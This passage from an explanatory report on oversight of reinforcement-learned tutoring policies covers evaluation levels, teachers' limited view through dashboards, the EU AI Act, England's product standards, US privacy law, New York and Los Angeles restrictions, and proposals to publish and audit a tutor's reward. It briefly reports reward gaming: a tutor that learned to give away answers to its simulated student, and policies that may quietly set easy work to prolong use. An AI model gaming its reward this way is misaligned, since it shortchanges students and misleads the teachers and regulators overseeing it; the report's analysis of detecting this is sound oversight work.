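| E1 | A component or single response | 12 | 1 |
| E2 | Quality of the teaching | 49 | 9 |
| E3 | Later task results or behaviour | 17 | 4 |
| E4 | Learning gains in real students | 9 | 1 |
| E5 | Transfer to new material, or delayed retention | 1 | 0 |

The Taipei trial is the only study in the last column to reach E4, and its learned policy chose only the problems. The study at E5 is the experiment by Oreopoulos and colleagues that tested pupils a week later, and its tutor had no such training.

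The levels describe what researchers measured, so a high level doesn't mean that the tutor worked. The tutor Ruffle&Riley reached E4 because its developers tested real learners. Those learners were more engaged than people who only read the material, but they didn't learn significantly more. E3 doesn't even require real students, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues reached it with a language model as the student.

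Adak and colleagues covered only work on conversational tutors published up to the end of August 2026, but their definitions can apply more widely. Mandel's game would reach E3 because players completed more levels, and Bassen's linear algebra scheduler would reach E4 because learners took a test. Atkinson's 1972 vocabulary policy would reach E5 because his students still knew the words when they came back a week later. EDUARDO's test on a new problem wouldn't qualify for E5, since a language model took it.

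## Who can inspect, override or forbid a tutoring policy

Monitoring helps students only if somebody can act on the results. Teachers are closest to the students, but they can see and change only part of what a policy does. Governments and school districts can set conditions for tutors or keep them out of classrooms. Their rules have different purposes, but a useful test of each is whether it would reveal that a company had trained its tutor to increase the time students spend using it.

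### What teachers can see and change

Teachers mostly see summaries, such as how long each pupil used the tutor and which skills it rates as mastered. They can often choose the topic, limit the time or skip the tutor. In New York City's high-school pilots, for example, teachers pick the texts for the tool Brisk Teaching and set its objectives and limits. None of these controls changes the reward used to train a tutoring policy. The instructors in Shen's logic course came closer, because their rule about practice problems blocked the easiest way to save time.

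A teacher can hardly check a policy's choices one by one. If 30 pupils do 15 problems each, the policy makes 450 choices in a lesson, and spending five seconds on each would take the teacher more than 37 minutes. Most choices would look reasonable anyway, since an easy problem is often the right one.

If a policy drifts from setting easy problems half the time to 60% of the time, each pupil gets one or two more of them per lesson, which nobody would notice. Across the class, the number of easy problems rises from about 225 to 270, far more than chance would explain if the choices are independent. A teacher would learn more by comparing the class total with last month's than by looking at any one pupil's record.

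A policy that keeps learning, like Ruan and colleagues' mathematics guide, can also change after a teacher has approved it.

There is little direct evidence on how well teachers override learned policies. The University of Maryland trial offers only indirect evidence, because its assistant was not a learned tutoring policy. By the end of the term, only two instructors had switched the assistant from its default of giving direct answers. Some of the others may have preferred direct answers, but a safeguard that depends on busy teachers changing a default will probably go unused in many classes.

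A dashboard would show a teacher how many minutes students used the tutor, but not whether the policy was rewarded for those minutes. In Taipei, the policy was rewarded for matching problems to students' estimated skill, but a suspicious teacher might have concluded that it was rewarded for time, because students spent extra time on the adaptive sequence.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on uses of AI it classes as high-risk. According to the text in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, these include evaluating learning outcomes in schools, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". Read literally, this describes most sequencing policies, because they choose the next problem using knowledge tracing's evaluation of what a student has learned.

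The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) distinguish summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification or comes at the end of a course, from formative evaluation, which helps students improve along the way. Only systems that contribute to a summative decision would count as high-risk. Tutoring systems that give feedback and adaptive systems that adjust difficulty would not.

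There is a decent argument for this, since getting an easier exercise matters much less than failing an exam, and a teacher can correct the choice the next day. But under the guidelines, each system's effect on a student's path through education counts, and a policy that sets slightly too many easy problems for three years could affect that path without ever giving a grade.

The boundary of the high-risk category is also awkward. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a learning assistant whose end-of-unit reports help teachers decide final grades. A separate entry in the Act covers systems that assess what level of education a student should get, and the draft applies it to choosing the next course or training module. A policy that picks the next module might therefore be high-risk, while one that picks the next problem usually would not be, even if both had the same reward.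 Letting a teacher override the choice of module would not by itself take the policy out of the category.

The Act exempts some minor uses on its high-risk list, but never systems that profile people. A tutor that estimates each pupil's learning speed probably does profile them, and so can't be exempted. This matters only if the tutor is on the list, and the draft implies that most tutors aren't. Language apps that people choose to use by themselves would also be off the list, unless they lead to a recognised qualification.

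The guidelines aren't law, but the compliance company Secure Privacy expects authorities to use them as a starting point. The Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026.

The Act requires a high-risk tutor to be designed so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The tutor must log events automatically, and the provider and the school must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The provider must also write technical documentation that explains what the tutor is designed to optimise.

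That last duty passes the test, since an honest answer would have to mention minutes of use. But the documentation is for authorities, so a parent or teacher wouldn't normally see it. The logs would show which problems the tutor chose and when, but not the reward it received for choosing them.

These duties are not yet in force:

| Provision | When it applies | Does it cover an ordinary tutor? |
|---|---|---|
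| Ban on harmful manipulation | Since February 2025 | Yes |
| Ban on inferring emotions in education | Since February 2025 | Yes, if it uses faces, voices or other biometric data |
| Support for staff's understanding of AI | Since February 2025, in weaker form since July 2026 | Yes |
| High-risk duties, including oversight, logs and documentation | From 2 December 2027 | Mostly not, under the draft guidelines |

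The high-risk duties were due in August 2026. That summer, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed those for education until 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The regulation attributes the heavier than expected burden on companies to late technical standards and to member states' delays in setting up the bodies that would check compliance. It also softened the duty on companies and schools to make sure their staff understand AI, and now requires them to take measures to support that understanding.

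The manipulation ban may not cover a tutor trained to keep children at the screen. It applies to deceptive or manipulative techniques that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age. These rules might prohibit a tutor from making a child feel guilty every night for logging off, but they probably wouldn't prohibit it from favoring enjoyable, easy exercises, even though that might keep the child at the screen just as long.

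Under the emotion ban, a company can't use a camera to estimate how interested pupils look in class and reward the tutoring policy for it, except for medical or safety reasons. It can still reward the policy for the minutes pupils spend with the tutor, though this is a cruder measure of engagement. The ban is probably worthwhile anyway, since a bored child can look attentive and the camera would intrude on everyone.

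### England's product safety standards

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* is guidance for companies that supply schools and colleges in England. The department first published these product safety standards in January 2025 and added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation on 19 January 2026. Several of the additions address problems that researchers have found in tutors:

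| Problem | What the department expects of a product |
|---|---|
| Answer handover | Hints or partial steps first, and a full solution only after a genuine attempt |
| Reliance on help | Reports to teachers on how often pupils get the product to do their thinking |
| Overuse | Default time limits, including a hard stop that pupils can't bypass |
| Emotional pressure | No flattery, guilt, fear or claims that classmates have already finished |
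| Engagement for its own sake | No interactions designed to prolong use for engagement or revenue |

The last row comes closest to regulating the reward itself. A tutor trained to increase minutes of use would almost certainly fail that requirement. The department also expects that products should neither keep asking questions without a clear teaching purpose nor change how they respond when a pupil tries to leave.

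A school would still have trouble finding out what reward a tutoring policy was trained on. The department wants teachers to see how long each pupil uses the product, but like any other dashboard, this wouldn't show the reward. The department also expects developers to publish a plan for the product's effect on child development, including the outcomes they will measure. A company could list reading scores in that plan and still train its policy to maximise minutes of use. A more promising provision is that the product's "decision-making processes" should be understandable and accessible to government agencies and users. A school could reasonably argue that this includes the reward, but the standards don't mention rewards.

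Two of the expectations could also hinder good tutors. The department doesn't want products to show complete worked examples by default, except in cases such as reviewing earlier material. Yet in the chemistry experiment that Shen described, worked examples saved students a lot of time with no significant loss of learning. A beginner may need to see a solution before they can make a sensible attempt.

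The rule about genuine attempts is also hard to apply, because software that counts attempts can't easily tell a real struggle from deliberate mistakes. One of Rotter and colleagues' students was tempted to make such mistakes.

The standards cover only generative AI, which creates text or other material. They would apply to a conversational tutor, but not to a separate program that picks exercises from a fixed bank, even if it were rewarded for minutes of use.

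The product safety expectations are not law, so their effect depends largely on whether schools refuse products that don't meet them. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspects that many tools already in schools fall short. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites examples of what the standards mean in practice, for use in an online resource that Oxford and the department are developing. These examples should help, since terms like "genuine attempt" can be interpreted in many ways.

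### Federal guidance and privacy law in the United States

The US federal government has mostly left these decisions to states and school districts. In a July 2025 letter, the Department of Education told schools they could spend federal grants on AI tutoring. In August 2026 it sent another letter, about limits on technology in schools. K-12 Dive reports that the department warned against confusing educational technology with consumer technology but called limits on devices a local decision. Neither letter requires a company to disclose what its tutor is trained to maximize.

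Privacy law gives families more specific rights. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) lets parents see their child's education records, and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) restricts what online services can collect from children under 13. New York State also requires every vendor to sign an agreement about student information and explain what data it collects and how it protects that data.

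A parent might therefore learn that a tutor records minutes of use, but nearly every tutor does that, often for good reasons. The formula that turns those minutes into a reward isn't a record about any child, so a company could follow all three laws and still train its policy to keep children online.

When the Federal Trade Commission revised the COPPA rules, it proposed limits on notifications that prompt children to keep using a service, but dropped those limits from the final version in 2025. They would have affected reminders like Duolingo's, but not how the app chose exercises once a child had opened it.

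### Limits in New York City and Los Angeles

The two largest American school districts went much further in September 2026. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) announced a one-year moratorium on students' direct use of generative AI from preschool to eighth grade. The moratorium affects nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the system. Up to 50,000 high-school students can take part in five pilots, and the district makes exceptions for students who have disabilities, are learning English or are taking career courses.

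The Los Angeles school district restricted generative AI for all students in the 2026–27 school year. Dale (2026) reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that software now blocks it on the district's laptops and tablets. Previously, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools after some training. A district committee will recommend future rules by the end of the school year.

These limits block a chatbot regardless of its reward. They would exclude both a tutor rewarded for minutes of use and one rewarded for students' scores on unaided tests a month later, and nobody would learn which was which. That can be reasonable when a district cannot tell them apart. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, quotes the parent campaigner Kelly Clancy, who argues that restrictions can push companies to remove their most problematic features. The same pressure might lead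 a company to change its tutor's reward, if districts asked about it.

But rules that cover only generative AI leave out many of the tutoring policies discussed so far. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* makes clear that the restrictions on students' use apply only to generative AI. Schools could therefore keep using a program that chose fourth graders' exercises to maximise their time on it, subject to the city's review of software and its recommended limit of 30 minutes of individual screen time a day.

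Even generative AI is hard to separate from other software because it is "entering into so much stuff," Victor Lee of Stanford University told Klein. New York is switching off AI features in 38 programs but hadn't named the programs when the policy came out, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026). Los Angeles told students not to interact with the AI summaries in Google's search results, though students will still see them.

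The time limits in New York's pilots may be their most useful constraint on the reward. Students use Quill, a writing tool, for about 15 minutes a week and Edia, a mathematics tool, for 20. If the limit is firm, a policy gains nothing by keeping a student longer, though it could still assign pleasant, easy work so that everyone uses the full time. The district also needs to state some limits more clearly. It lists Brisk Teaching at 20 to 40 minutes a week, but also at 10 to 15 minutes once or twice a week, which adds up to between 10 and 30.

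New York could also ask vendors about the reward when it approves software. The mayor's office promised a review of every technology tool, including evidence of its effect on learning and standards for vendors' transparency. The schools currently check only privacy and security before approving a tool, and say they still need to build the capacity to judge how well it teaches. Asking about the reward would take much less work than measuring learning, and the district is large enough to give vendors a strong reason to answer.

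### Publishing the reward

The case for disclosing a tutor's reward is that the people it affects can't infer it from the tutor's behaviour or from usage records, whereas the company can look it up. A buyer who knew that the tutor was rewarded for minutes of use could refuse the product, negotiate a different reward or at least watch for the tutor setting easy work.

A useful description of a tutoring policy would give each quantity in the reward with its units and weight, how far ahead the policy optimizes, and any rules that limit its choices. Without units, "50% mastery" would have been a true but misleading summary of Olukola and Rahimi's mixed reward, because engagement was measured in much larger numbers. The description would also give the date of the last change, since the reward a school approved in September might be different by January.

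The statement should also cover how the company chooses which version to release. Suppose it trains ten policies purely on test gains, and they teach equally well but differ in average session length, with a standard deviation of three minutes. If session lengths are normally distributed across policies, releasing the one with the longest sessions will add about 4.6 minutes per session, on average, compared with picking a policy at random. The company could still truthfully say that it trained the policy only on test gains. The statement should cover A/B tests too, because they can favour minutes of use even without reinforcement learning.

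Even a complete and honest statement of a tutor's reward can make it sound better than it is. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues rewarded a tutor when its simulated student solved a problem after tutoring, which most parents would probably like. Without a penalty for giving away the answer, the tutor learned to do so. To predict this from the statement, a reader would need to know that the student was retested on the same problem with the tutor's messages still in view, and to guess that the tutor would therefore learn to give away the answer.

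An outside auditor could check that the published reward matches the training code, read a sample of lessons, and test which option the policy picks when one would keep students longer and the other would teach them more. The school or a public body should choose the auditor, because an auditor who depends on the vendor for future work has a reason to be lenient.

Duolingo published the method behind its notifications, and the CK-12 Foundation described the objectives for its hints. Companies will still object that the reward is a trade secret, with some justification, because finding good weights can take years of experiments and a competitor could copy the weights in an afternoon. Student records and course material are harder to copy, though, and probably worth more. Where the exact weights are valuable, the company could show them to an auditor in confidence and publish only which quantities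 the reward includes and roughly how much each counts.

Some students would exploit a reward they could read about, but the student who considered making mistakes on purpose had worked out the rule without being told. Before buying a tutor, a school needs to know whether it will stop working once students know its reward.

Cost is a stronger objection to audits than to disclosure. Disclosure takes little time because the vendor only has to write down a formula that is already in the code. If a full audit cost $60,000, a vendor with 3,000 pupils would pay $20 per pupil, while one with 600,000 would pay 10 cents. Requiring the same audit of every vendor could leave schools with a few large vendors, which are not obviously more trustworthy than small ones.

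Schools could ask every vendor for the statement and require a full audit only above a certain number of pupils. Since many districts buy the same products, they could also share the cost and results of audits. The EU's amending law set a precedent by simplifying documentation for small and medium-sized companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. But pupils who use a small vendor's product would get less protection, so a school should still be able to order an audit when it sees a problem.

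Many small vendors also build their tutors on a language model from a much larger company and may not know what rewards were used to train it. Under the English standards, some requirements have to be met further up the supply chain, but the school's direct supplier is responsible for assuring that they are. A supplier with a few thousand pupils has little power to make a large AI company answer questions about its training. It could at least name the model, disclose any rewards it used itself, and say what it had been unable to find out.
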